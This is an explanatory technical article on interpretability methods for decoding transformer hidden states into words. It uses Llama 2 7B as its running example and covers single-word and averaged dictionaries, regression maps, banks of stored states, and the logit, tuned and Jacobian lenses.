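# Decoding the middle layers of a transformer into words: how an approximate token dictionary is built and what its word lists show

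## Hidden states and the two dictionaries a transformer comes with

A token dictionary is a table that gives each word in a language model's vocabulary a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, uses one such table to turn input words into vectors and another to turn its final vectors into predictions of the next word. Dozens of layers lie in between, and no table gives the meaning of the vectors that pass through them. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, have tried to construct this missing table, a *middle dictionary*, so that they can turn vectors from the middle of a network into lists of words. Such lists are easy to produce, but judging whether to believe them is harder and requires some understanding of the vectors and of the dictionaries the model already has.

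The running example is Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in July 2023. It has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It is old and small by today's standards, but its design is typical, and anyone can download it and inspect every parameter.

### From tokens to hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta built the model's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges frequent neighbours into longer units. As a result, a common word ends up as one token and a rare word as several. Tokens are case-sensitive, so "ball" and "Ball" are different tokens. Every prompt starts with a dummy token.

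The *input dictionary* (or embedding matrix) has one row of 4,096 numbers for each token. The model looks up the row for each token in the prompt, and that row is the same whatever the surrounding text. The model then keeps one vector per token position and changes it layer by layer. The vector at one position after one layer is a *hidden state*. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) reports that Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in every hidden state. Each position therefore has 33 states that one could try to decode, counting the input vector.

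Each layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, layer ℓ computes

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The attention term brings in information from other positions. The feed-forward term comes from a small network that processes each position separately. The last hidden state is the input vector plus everything the layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream* and treats it as a channel through which layers communicate. Each layer's addition stays in the sum until another layer cancels it.

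In models of this type, attention takes information only from the current position and earlier ones. In a prompt that begins "I like the red ball", the hidden state at "like" can depend only on the dummy token, "I" and "like". It cannot contain information from the later word "red". A word list decoded from that state must come from those three tokens or from what the model has learned to associate with them.

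Before each attention and feed-forward block, and once more before the output, Llama 2 applies root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm), which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned scale. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on the model's predecessor, gives training stability as the reason. The blocks receive a rescaled copy, while the stream itself is not rescaled and usually grows in length with depth. The direction of a hidden state therefore affects later computation more than its length does, and most methods for reading hidden states rescale them too.

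### Reading a vector with a dictionary

To compare two vectors one multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. This is the inner product, $\langle a, b\rangle = \sum_i a_i b_i$. Dividing it by the two lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\langle a,b\rangle}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Their cosine typically has a size of about one over the square root of the number of dimensions. Llama 2 7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine of two unrelated vectors there is typically about 1/64, or 0.016, in size.

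The *output dictionary* (the unembedding matrix) has the same shape as the input dictionary, 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state and takes its inner product with every row. This gives one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A token whose row points in much the same direction as the state gets a high probability of coming next.

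*Reading a vector with a dictionary* means applying the scoring step to that vector by taking its inner product with each token's vector in the dictionary, sorting the tokens by score, and looking at the top of the list. This can be done with a vector from any layer and with any dictionary, not just the last layer and the output dictionary. The result may not be sensible, because any vector gives a score to all 32,000 tokens and some token always comes first.

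### One table or two

Some models, such as GPT-2, use a single table for both jobs, and their dictionaries are called *tied*. Llama 2 7B has *untied* dictionaries, two separate tables of 131 million numbers each, which together make up about 4% of its parameters. The share is larger in smaller models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) puts it at over 73% for a model of 70 million parameters and about 9% at 2.8 billion, so tying saves a lot in small models. Developers have mostly tied the dictionaries in smaller models and kept them separate in larger ones. The Qwen3 family has tied dictionaries up to 4 billion parameters and untied ones from 8 billion. Llama 3 has two tables, while *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 among the small and medium models that still tie them.

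When a model's input and output dictionaries are untied, it is unclear which one hidden states should be compared with. McCormick, in *Patterns and Messages*, compares GPT-2's internal vectors with its vocabulary and doubts whether the technique can carry over to models with two dictionaries. The choice matters because the unembedding is not the inverse of the embedding. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with no layers, only an input and an output dictionary, could do nothing better than guess the next token from the current one. The best pair of dictionaries for that purpose would map "Barack" to "Obama", whereas an inverse would map "Barack" back to itself. In a full model, the input vector still flows straight through to the output along the residual stream, so some of this pairing survives.

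In Llama 2 7B, reading the input vector of "play" with the output dictionary, before any layer has run, gives high scores to "ground" and "offs", which would complete "playground" and "playoffs". The input vector of "to" gives high scores to pieces that would extend it into "topping" or "toast". These guesses are usually wrong in context and disappear within the first few layers.

In Llama 2 7B, the correlation between a token's input vector and its output vector averages 0.016, where correlation means the cosine after subtracting from each vector the mean of its own entries. This is about 1/64, the typical size of a correlation between random vectors. Random correlations can be positive or negative, so they would cancel in a plain average over 32,000 tokens, and a plain average of 0.016 would indicate a real but tiny alignment. Either way, the two vectors are so weakly related that decoding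 a word's input vector with the output dictionary does not return that word.

Other untied models look the same. Lopardo and colleagues found that the mean cosine between a token's two vectors was 0.012 in OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B, and *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) found the two vectors largely perpendicular across several untied models. The two dictionaries still arrange the vocabulary in a similar pattern, but the pattern is oriented differently in each. When Lopardo and colleagues rotated one dictionary as a whole to fit the other, the mean cosine rose to 0.440 in OLMo-1B and 0.456 in Pythia-2.8B. An unrestricted linear map raised it to 0.574 and 0.518. In Llama 2 7B, too, words with related meanings sit at about the same angle to each other in both dictionaries.

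Because the directions differ, one hidden state can hold some words as input vectors and others as output vectors, with little interference. This partly answers McCormick's doubt, because in an untied model each dictionary can be a sensible reference for the words held in its own vectors.

### How long the input word stays readable

The output dictionary is clearly useful in the last layers, since the model itself applies it there. How long the input dictionary stays useful is less clear. One can test this by running a 37-token prompt that starts with "I like the red ball" through Llama 2 7B, rescaling each hidden state to length one, and reading it with the input dictionary. At the position of "like", the word "like" stays readable through about 30 layers. The same is true of "ball", with some confusion between "ball" and "Ball". The score, or *amplitude*, falls over the early layers and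 then stays roughly level at 0.15 to 0.2 from about the 10th layer on, which is ten times the score of a random direction.

If a dictionary vector has length one, the squared amplitude is the fraction of the state's squared length that lies in that word's direction. An amplitude between 0.15 and 0.2 therefore corresponds to about 3%. This figure is approximate because this reading rescales the states but not the dictionary vectors, which may not have length one.

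It is surprising that the input word's amplitude levels off. Excluding the first two layers and the last, the hidden states before and after a layer have an average cosine of 0.92. If each layer's changes were unrelated to the input word, the word's amplitude should shrink by that factor at every layer, to less than half after ten layers and less than a fifth after twenty. The layers therefore seem to leave the word's direction unchanged or to renew it, though we can't tell which from a single prompt.

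A transformer's design suggests that some trace of the current token should persist in its hidden states. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) describes the additive stream as a bias towards carrying the current token forward, while training pushes the same state towards predicting the next one. It treats what remains of the current token as a source of interference. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that most hidden states in BERT, an older transformer that attends in both directions, still reveal their input token, though less reliably with depth.

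This pattern does not hold for every word. "Like" and "ball" are common words with a token each, and words that span several tokens behave differently. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) used probes, small classifiers trained to recover tokens from hidden states, on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. It found an "erasure" effect, in which information about the individual tokens drops away at the last token of multi-token words and names. Information about the whole word may take its place. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) artificially split words that normally have a single token, and compared the hidden state at the final piece with the input dictionary. The match with the original, unsplit word was best in the middle layers and declined afterwards. So when a word enters the model in pieces, the input dictionary can recover the whole word and can lose the pieces.

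### Too many words for the space

Any dictionary of this size is necessarily imprecise. A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens. A dictionary with more vectors than dimensions is called *overcomplete*, and some of its vectors must overlap.

Overlap between word vectors can raise the score of a word that isn't in the state. Suppose vectors had only two numbers and the vocabulary three words: "red" at (1, 0), "ball" at (0, 1) and "big" at, say, (0.6, 0.8). A state equal to the vector for "red" then scores 1 for "red", 0 for "ball" and 0.6 for "big". The 0.6 comes only from the overlap between "big" and "red". In two dimensions, a third vector has to overlap with at least one of the other two.

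With 4,096 dimensions the forced overlap is far milder, and one can calculate how mild. Write the cosines of all pairs of N unit vectors into a square table. The diagonal holds N ones, but the rank of the table cannot exceed the number of dimensions d, and from this it follows that the squares of all its entries add up to at least N²/d. Take away the diagonal, and the average squared cosine between *different* vectors is at least

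$$\frac{N-d}{d\,(N-1)}$$

For N = 32,000 and d = 4,096, the square root of this is 0.0146. Random directions give 0.0156, which is close to the best possible arrangement.

Actual dictionaries overlap more than that. Guha measured the cosines between all pairs of vectors in the input dictionaries of dozens of models and took the mean plus two standard deviations as the boundary between accidental and meaningful similarity. For Llama 2 7B the boundary is 0.0645. He calls the rule a heuristic, so the exact number matters less than the shape of the distribution, which has a large bulk of unrelated pairs near zero and a long tail of pairs well above it, such as "cat" with "Cat" or "cats". Lack of room explains the small overlaps in the bulk but not the tail, since the model had enough space to keep those related words apart.

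### Hidden states as bags of words

The additive stream suggests a simple way to describe a hidden state in language. If layers add word vectors to it, then the state should be close to a weighted sum of dictionary vectors,

$$h \approx \sum_t a_t v_t$$

where $v_t$ is the dictionary vector of token *t* and $a_t$ its strength. *Bag-of-words decoding* means describing the state by the tokens with the largest strengths, together with those strengths. The list has no order, because a sum has none: the vector for "red" plus the vector for "ball" is the same state as "ball" plus "red". Scoring by inner products is the crudest way to estimate the strengths, since overlapping vectors pick up credit for each other, as "big" did above.

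The idea that a middle-layer state is such a sum is an assumption, and the built-in dictionaries only partly support it. The input dictionary accounts for the current word, which makes up about 3% of the state. The output dictionary, applied early (a technique known as the *logit lens*), shows candidates for the next word, but most are plausible only from about the middle of the network onwards. Neither dictionary clearly shows what attention has brought in from earlier positions, such as the "red" that the state at "ball" would need to represent a red ball. Guha estimates that Llama 2 7B could fit about 40 million nearly perpendicular directions into its hidden states, of which the two dictionaries take up 64,000. He warns that the absolute figure is unreliable, and it measures how many directions could fit, which may be far more than the model uses. It also doesn't show what else the middle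 states hold or whether words can describe it.

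## Building a dictionary by running single words through the model

A dictionary for the middle layers has to come from the model's own behaviour. The easiest way to build one is to feed the model one word at a time and save the vector it has computed for that word a few layers in. A first attempt, from October 2023, covers a little over 500 words of Llama 2 7B's vocabulary. It is crude, but it produces word lists that neither built-in dictionary gives.

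### The recipe

1. Choose the words. The list contains the words of the sample prompt ("I like the red ball…") and 500 more, picked at random from a list of 3,000 common English words.
2. Put each word in a prompt of its own, directly after the start token (the dummy token that begins every prompt), and run the model.
3. Take the hidden state at the word's position after the second layer and scale it to length one. Call it $v$.
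4. Remove the part of $v$ that lies along the start token's vector $s$.
5. From what remains, remove the part that lies along the word's own input vector $e$.
6. Scale the rest to length one again and enter it in the dictionary.

With $s$ and $e$ also scaled to length one, steps 4 to 6 are

$$v' = v - \langle s, v\rangle\, s, \qquad v'' = v' - \langle e, v'\rangle\, e, \qquad m = \frac{v''}{\|v''\|}$$

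Subtracting a vector's component along some direction is a *projection*. The resulting vector is perpendicular to that direction, so its component in that direction is zero.

The prompt contains only the start token and the word, so the state at the word's position can depend only on those two tokens. Once the start token's contribution is removed, the rest must come from how the model processes the word.

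The word also has to come second in the prompt. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that in Llama 2 7B two entries of the hidden state at the first position grow to about 2,557 and −1,507, while a typical entry is around 0.2. These *massive activations* first appear in the output of layer 2, where the recipe saves its vectors. According to *House of Cards* (2024), the first position triggers them in Llama 2, not the start token itself. Any word placed first would therefore get a vector that consists almost entirely of the same two huge entries.

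Placing the word second doesn't keep massive activations out of every entry. In Llama 2 7B the first full stop or line break in a text also has them, and a full stop that follows the start token is the first one in its prompt, so the dictionary's vector for the full stop is probably useless. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) adds that words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of", can have them too. Sun and colleagues saw this in several other models but not in Llama 2 7B, so a dictionary for another model would need its own check.

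The first two layers change the hidden state a great deal, and by amounts that vary from word to word, while most later layers make small changes. The dictionary therefore uses the second layer's output, the earliest point after these large changes.

Step 5 removes the input vector to keep the new dictionary from duplicating the input dictionary. A word's input vector stays readable through most of the network, as the previous section described for "like" and "ball". *InTraVisTo* (2025), which presents a tool that displays hidden states as words, similarly reports that the vectors of the input and output tokens often coexist through the entire stack. Without step 5, a match with "ball" at the position of "ball" might only repeat what the input dictionary already shows.

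The final rescaling makes scores comparable between words. It also makes a word's squared score exactly equal to its share of a length-one state, whereas the two were only approximately equal with the input dictionary.

### What the projections leave behind

Removing two directions one after the other is not the same as removing both. An example with three-number vectors makes this visible. The numbers are invented, and the check is an addition to the recipe. Take

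$$s = (1, 0, 0), \qquad e = (0.6, 0.8, 0), \qquad v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.707)$$

Removing $s$ from $v$ gives (0, 0.5, 0.707). The inner product of this vector with $e$ is 0.4, so removing $e$ means subtracting 0.4$e$, which gives (−0.24, 0.18, 0.707). The result is perpendicular to $e$, but its component along $s$ is now −0.24 instead of 0, because $e$ points partly along $s$.

Removing $s$ and $e$ jointly starts with subtracting the $s$ component from $e$, which leaves the direction (0, 1, 0). Removing that direction from (0, 0.5, 0.707) gives (0, 0, 0.707). After rescaling, the sequential result has a cosine of 0.92 with this correct answer, so about 15% of its squared length still lies along directions that should have been removed.

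In general, the leftover along $s$ is $-\langle s,e\rangle\langle e,v'\rangle$. The example uses a large overlap of 0.6 between $s$ and $e$. Two unrelated vectors in Llama 2 7B have a cosine of about 1/64, so the leftover would be negligible. The mistake probably does little harm to the dictionary, but avoiding it takes no extra work.

A bigger uncertainty is whether $s$ means the start token's input vector or its state after layer 2, which the recipe doesn't specify. If it is the state, $s$ has almost all its length in the two massive coordinates, and projecting it out leaves nearly everything else untouched. The states at other positions have a cosine of only about 0.1 with the start token's state, so the projection removes about 1% of their squared length.

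Neither version of $s$ matches what the start token adds to a word's state, because attention multiplies the start token's state by two learned matrices before adding it. These matrices can turn the state in any direction, so subtracting $s$ may not remove the start token's contribution. Subtracting an average over many words would do this better, for reasons given below.

### What the dictionary shows in the sample prompt

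At the position of "like", the middle dictionary gives both "I" and "like", along with a few other pronouns. Neither of the built-in dictionaries clearly shows the preceding word, so the presence of "I" suggests that attention has brought some information about it into the state at "like", and that a vector saved from a separate run can detect that information.

At "ball", the words "I", "red" and "ball" are all near the top of the list. This may only mean that the state carries traces of several earlier words. It doesn't necessarily show that the model has marked the ball as red, since "I" doesn't describe the ball.

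The matches are very weak at layer 0, the input vectors, and at layer 32, the final states. Some of the weakness at layer 0 comes from how the dictionary is built. The state at "like" in layer 0 is the input vector of "like", and step 5 makes the dictionary vector of "like" perpendicular to it, so the score for that word must be zero. The weak matches at layer 32 are better evidence that the model keeps its middle vocabulary in a separate part of the space, because no step removes the output vectors. They fit with the large change that the last layer makes to the states.

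Reading "red" at the position of "ball" also assumes that attention preserves the direction of the "red" vector. The dictionary vector for "red" comes from the position of "red" itself, but the information that reaches "ball" has passed through the attention matrices, which may change its direction. A high score for "red" at "ball" would mean that part of the direction survives the transfer, but the information could still be present if the score is low.

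### The effect of a short candidate list

The reading at "ball" uses only the 28 different tokens in the prompt as candidates, not the full list of more than 500. This makes the plot easier to read, because unrelated words can no longer fill the top ranks. It also means that the best match will always be a word from the prompt, whatever the state contains. A word that isn't in the prompt, such as "toy", cannot appear even if the model has associated it with the ball.

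Chance alone could produce a fairly good result here. Five words could have influenced the state at "ball": "I", "like", "the", "red" and "ball" itself. The plot shows the top eight of 28 candidates, and a random ranking would place three or more of those five words there about 12% of the time. Three of them did appear, all near the top, so the result is somewhat better than the 12% figure suggests, but it comes from one position in one prompt.

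The shorter list doesn't remove the confusion between pronouns either, because "We", "my" and "It" are in the prompt too. A stronger test would mix the prompt's words with thousands of others and measure, over many prompts, how often the true earlier words rank above the others.

### Weaknesses of the first version

The recipe came with two warnings. First, the vectors after the second layer probably mix several kinds of content, including some that belongs to the output dictionary. *InTraVisTo* supports this, finding that the output token's vector often takes shape in the first layers. Second, the middle layers may not work with word-sized meanings at all, in which case mapping every direction to a token would miss relations between words and other grammatical information.

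Another problem is that the vectors come from layer 2 but are used to read all later layers. Each layer makes small changes that add up, so a weak match in layer 20 may only mean that the vectors no longer fit.

Each word is also run in only one context, which is an unusual one, and the method doesn't remove what all the word vectors have in common. The scores aren't compared with a baseline from a dictionary of random or shuffled vectors, and the results come from a single model. These gaps make it hard to interpret the "I" that appears in the word lists at both "like" and "ball". It could be a trace of the "I" in the text, or the vector for "I" could match almost every state. Running a prompt without "I" would show which explanation is right.

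### How closely single-word states resemble real ones

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) tested the practice of giving each word one context on a larger scale. In *Tokenized SAEs*, they built almost the same table, recording each token's state after the start token, but they made one for every layer and left out the projections. They then compared the last state of each of 38,000 prompts with all the single-token states of the same layer.

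In every model and layer tested, the closest entry in the table had a very high cosine similarity with the real hidden state. The entry for the token at that position was often nearly as close. It was the closest of all more than 20% of the time, ignoring differences in capitals and spaces, even for Gemma 2B with its 256,000 tokens, where random guessing would almost never pick the right one. But if the true rate is near 20%, a different token is closest in about four cases out of five. The high cosines are also less impressive than they look, because hidden states share a common component that raises the cosine between any two of them.

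Dooms and Wilhelm used the table to improve a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a small number of directions at a time. They found that many of its directions restated the current token, so they used the table to supply that information instead. In Pythia 1.4B, replacing the layer-12 states with rebuilt ones raised the model's prediction error by 7.6% without the table and by 4.5% with it. At layer 20, the table reduced the increase from 15.5% to 12.1%. Both autoencoders had little training, but the gain in each layer suggests that a single-word vector captures a sizeable part of what a state contains.

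This supports using the table to find the word at the current position. It doesn't test the more interesting use, which is finding earlier words, such as "red" in the state at "ball".

### Averaging over many contexts

The obvious improvement is to collect a word's hidden states from many ordinary sentences and take their mean. If $C_t$ is a set of places where token $t$ occurs, and $h_\ell(c)$ is the state at place $c$ after layer $\ell$, then

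$$v_t^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|C_t|}\sum_{c \in C_t} h_\ell(c)$$

Averaging over contexts keeps what they have in common and tends to cancel what differs between them. If the differences are independent, averaging divides their length by the square root of the number of contexts, so ten contexts reduce it to about a third and a hundred to a tenth.

The best evidence for this is older and comes from BERT. In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) made word vectors from isolated words and from averages over 10 and 100 sentences, then tested them on tasks such as predicting which words people find similar. The averages did better throughout, but going from 10 sentences to 100 added little. Sometimes the gain from using 10 sentences instead of an isolated word was also small. On matching English words with their Finnish translations, isolated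 words scored 0.486 and ten-sentence averages 0.503, where 1 would mean the right translation always came first. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021), by contrast, reports that isolated words perform "dismally" on standard tests.

It is unclear how much of this applies to Llama 2. BERT was trained on longer texts and rarely on single words. Llama 2, however, processes tokens from left to right, so every prompt starts with the model processing a start token and one other token. The tests also measure whether word vectors relate to each other sensibly, so a dictionary could do well on them and still give wrong word lists when used to decode a hidden state.

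Vulić and colleagues compared BERT's vectors for isolated words with human similarity judgements. Vectors averaged over the lowest six layers correlated with the judgements at 0.561, and those averaged over the top six at only 0.218. Information about the word itself is concentrated in the lower layers, so a table with one vector per word should fit the upper layers less well, even if its vectors come from those layers.

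Averaging has its own drawbacks. A word with two meanings, such as "bank", gets a vector somewhere between them that may not represent either well. The average also keeps information about the word's usual context. If "red" mostly follows "the", its vector will contain a trace of "the".

Averaging also has uses outside dictionaries. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Phukan and colleagues (2025) averaged the middle-layer states of a model's generated answer to reduce hallucinations in questions about images. That average is taken over the words of a single answer, so it gives a vector for the whole answer rather than for any one word.

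### Subtracting what all words share

Some of what a word's vector contains has nothing to do with that word. One can estimate this part by averaging the vectors of all N words in the dictionary, and then subtract it:

$$\tilde v_t^{(\ell)} = v_t^{(\ell)} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u} v_u^{(\ell)}$$

Suppose, for example, that each of 500 word vectors is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and its own part of length 1, and that all these parts are perpendicular to each other. Any two of the vectors then have a cosine of 0.9, even though the words are unrelated. Subtracting the mean of the 500 vectors lowers the cosine to −0.002.

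In Llama 2 7B, the common part comes from the tokens with massive activations. Sun and colleagues found that what attention adds from these tokens is nearly identical across positions and very similar across prompts. They concluded that the model uses these tokens to store a constant. Setting the massive activations to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their usual values changed almost nothing, so their variation matters little.

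This constant spreads to the other positions only after layer 2, once the massive activations have appeared. A dictionary built from layer 2 therefore doesn't contain it, but the later states read with that dictionary do. Its inner product with a given dictionary vector is the same wherever it occurs at the same strength, so it raises or lowers the scores of the same words at every position. Projecting out the start token's own state doesn't solve this. One has to subtract the mean from the states too, averaging over many ordinary positions in the same layer.

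Recent experiments on whether models can notice changes to their own internal states use similar vectors. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added vectors for known concepts to a model's hidden states and asked the model about them. In some conditions the model could detect and name the added concept. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), a follow-up, computes its concept vectors from single nouns such as "Dust" and "Trumpets", relative to a large set of baseline words.

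When a model correctly names a concept that an experimenter added as a vector, the vector must encode the word's identity in a form that later layers can use. A high score in a word list can't establish this. But the experimenter supplied the vector, often at a chosen strength, so the result doesn't show that the model produces the same vector when it processes ordinary text.

### One dictionary per layer

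Saving a table at every layer, and reading each state with the table from its own layer, fixes the problem of out-of-date vectors. This takes no extra runs, because the model computes all the layers anyway. Running all 32,000 tokens of Llama 2 in two-token prompts means processing 64,000 tokens, about as many as in a short book. Storage is the larger demand, since each table has 131 million numbers and all 32 together have 4.2 billion, well over half as many as the model itself.

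Using a separate table for each layer makes the layers harder to compare. If "red" scores 0.2 in layer 5 and 0.1 in layer 20, the word may be less strongly represented in layer 20, or that layer's table may be worse. A table of random vectors for each layer, rescaled in the same way, would at least show what score to expect by chance.

Such tables can help most in early layers. The main alternative defines a word's vector by its effect on the model's output. The Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does this, and its readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the model.

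### Predicting the vectors with a regression

Instead of storing a table for each layer, one can look for a rule that turns input vectors into middle-layer vectors. The simplest rule is a matrix. Collect many pairs of an input vector $e_i$ and the state $h_{\ell,i}$ at the same position after layer $\ell$, and choose the matrix $W_\ell$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \left\| W_\ell\, e_i - h_{\ell,i} \right\|^2 + \lambda \left\| W_\ell \right\|^2$$

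The first term asks for accurate predictions. The second penalises large entries in the matrix, and the number λ sets how strongly. This is *ridge regression*, and it has an exact solution. If the input vectors are the columns of a matrix $E$ and the states the columns of $H$, then

$$W_\ell = H E^\top \left(E E^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. It is best to subtract the means from both sets of vectors beforehand. The dictionary vector for token $t$ is then $W_\ell\, e_t$.

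This gives every token a vector, including tokens that never occurred in the sample. The rule also does some averaging, because a word that appears in many contexts pulls the matrix towards the mean of its states. Each matrix is also compact, with 16.8 million entries for Llama 2 7B, about an eighth as many as a full table.

The nearest precedent is *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023), which fitted matrices to map the states at each layer of GPT-2 and BERT, starting with the input vectors, to the states at every later layer. For GPT-2, they used a version with 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per state, and fitted the matrices on one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. On new sentences, the matrices consistently predicted the later states better than the unchanged earlier states did.

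They fitted the matrix without a penalty term. They had 9,000 examples and 1,600 coefficients for each predicted number, or between five and six examples per coefficient. At Llama 2's width of 4,096, the same sample would give only about two, and without a penalty the matrix would pick up a lot of noise.

Yom Din and colleagues also replaced individual parts of the network with linear maps. Replacing attention harmed the predictions least, although attention is the only part that brings in information from other words. This fits Dooms and Wilhelm's finding that the current token accounts for much of a state. It also suggests a limit, because a matrix that takes only the current token as input cannot show how a word changes with its context.

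A single matrix applies the same transformation to every word's input vector, so words with similar input vectors, such as "cat" and "Cat", get similar dictionary vectors even if the model's layers have learned to separate them. What the model has learned about one word, such as that "Paris" is a capital, appears in the dictionary vector only to the extent that the input vector already encodes it.

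Most recent work fits its maps in the other direction, from the middle layers to the output. The total size of the maps depends on how many points in the model get one. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) considers separate maps for each layer and the components inside it, at six points per layer plus two more, and finds that the maps approach half the size of the model. For Llama 2 7B, that would be 194 maps with 3.3 billion parameters. One map per layer would be only 8% of the model's size.

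### Looking up neighbours in a bank of states

Each method so far reduces a word to one vector per layer. One can also skip that step and keep the individual states. The result is a *bank*, a large collection of hidden states from real sentences, each with a note of the word and the sentence it came from. To read a new state $h$, one finds the entries $r_j$ with the highest cosine,

$$\underset{j}{\operatorname{top-}k}\; \cos(h, r_j)$$

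and lists their words. "Bank" the institution and "bank" of a river then have separate entries.

Krojer and colleagues used a bank to study how language models process images. In many such systems, a separate network cuts the image into patches and turns each into a vector, which the language model receives in place of a word's input vector. These image tokens have no entry in any dictionary, so it was unclear whether their hidden states resemble words.

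Krojer and colleagues built the bank by running 3 million image captions through each language model and saving states from eight layers, with at most 20 contexts per token. The model runs took about two hours of computing. Building the index brought the total to 13 hours, and storage came to 26 gigabytes. They then used the bank, the input dictionary and the output dictionary to read the hidden states of image patches in 15 systems. For each patch, GPT-5 judged whether any of the top five words fitted the image. On 1,020 cases that people also labelled, its agreement with them was substantial, at 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

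The judge accepted the reading for 68% of image tokens with the bank, 32% with the input dictionary and 24% with the output dictionary. An image containing the written word "couch" shows why the bank and the output dictionary differ. The bank returned "couch", while the output dictionary returned "potato", a guess at the next word.

A patch counted towards the 68% if just one of its five words fit, even if that word described something elsewhere in the image or was only loosely related to the patch. The bank also consisted of captions, so its words were likely to suit images, and Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that this choice may have influenced the judgements. Results ranged from 86% for one Molmo model to 33–35% for two of the larger systems. The researchers did not study whether the words they found affect what the system does.

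In tests on three of the systems, a random tenth of the bank did about as well as the full bank, reaching 72.5% compared with 71.6%. A hundredth of the bank reached 67.3% and a thousandth 58.4%. Even the smallest bank was well above the averages of the two built-in dictionaries, though those averages cover all 15 systems. Most of the gain seems to come from comparing states with other middle-layer states, with the number of contexts adding detail. Vulić and colleagues similarly saw only a small benefit from using more than ten sentences.

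The bank held text states from several layers, so Krojer and colleagues could see which layer an image token's nearest neighbours came from. Image tokens in the earliest layers mostly matched text states from later layers, often layer 8 or 16. For one combination of models, the best matches came from layer 16 regardless of the image token's layer. So a dictionary built from the same layer as the vector is not always the right one, at least for vectors that didn't start out as words.

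*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) rebuilt the method for four models, with up to 30 contexts per token, and compared it with a new technique that uses attention heads involved in reading text in images. The new technique did as well or better on all four. The comparison also showed that a small share of the nearest neighbours in the bank were blank spaces, which had a high cosine with the image token but no meaning. This happened mostly in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B. A component shared across states could cause this, since a state that contains little else would be fairly close to all the others. Krojer and colleagues had looked for a few oversized coordinates that might dominate the cosines and found no systematic sign of them, but a shared component can also be spread over many coordinates. Subtracting the mean before the lookup would be a simple test of this explanation.

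Unlike a dictionary, a bank also doesn't list the words in a state separately. If a state contains both "red" and "ball", its nearest neighbour may be "ball" in a sentence about a red ball. "Red" then appears only in the sentence, with no strength of its own, and if no sentence in the bank combines the two words, it may not appear at all.

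## Building a dictionary from the model's effect on its output

The dictionaries described so far record the state that each word produces. Another way to build a dictionary is to find, for each word, the direction in a middle layer that makes the model more likely to output it. For the last layer, these directions are the rows of the output dictionary. Finding them for earlier layers requires carrying these rows back.

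Three methods do this: the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens. All of them fit one formula, which replaces the layers after ℓ with a matrix $M_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\text{lens}_\ell(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(M_\ell h + b_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the output dictionary and "norm" is the model's final normalisation.

| Method | Matrix $M_\ell$ | Constant $b_\ell$ |
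|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | the identity, which changes nothing | zero |
| Tuned lens | trained to match the model's final prediction | trained along with the matrix |
| Jacobian lens | average effect of the layer on the last layer | zero |

If $u_t$ is the row of $W_U$ for token *t*, the inner product of $u_t$ with $M_\ell h$ equals the inner product of $M_\ell^\top u_t$ with $h$. The vector $v_t = M_\ell^\top u_t$ is therefore the token's dictionary vector for layer ℓ, and the rows of $W_U M_\ell$ make up the dictionary. Every token gets a vector, even if it never occurred in the texts used to compute $M_\ell$.

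*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows how to account for the final normalisation in the Jacobian lens. RMSNorm's division affects all tokens alike, so it can't change their order, but its learned scales can. To get the lens's ranking from plain inner products, one first has to multiply each row of $W_U$ by these scales.

### The logit lens

The logit lens uses the identity as its matrix, so it applies the output dictionary unchanged in every layer. The technique comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, who tried it on the 48-layer version of GPT-2. The earliest layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and the guesses improved in later layers. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" in earlier layers and the correct continuation, "oregressive", in later ones.

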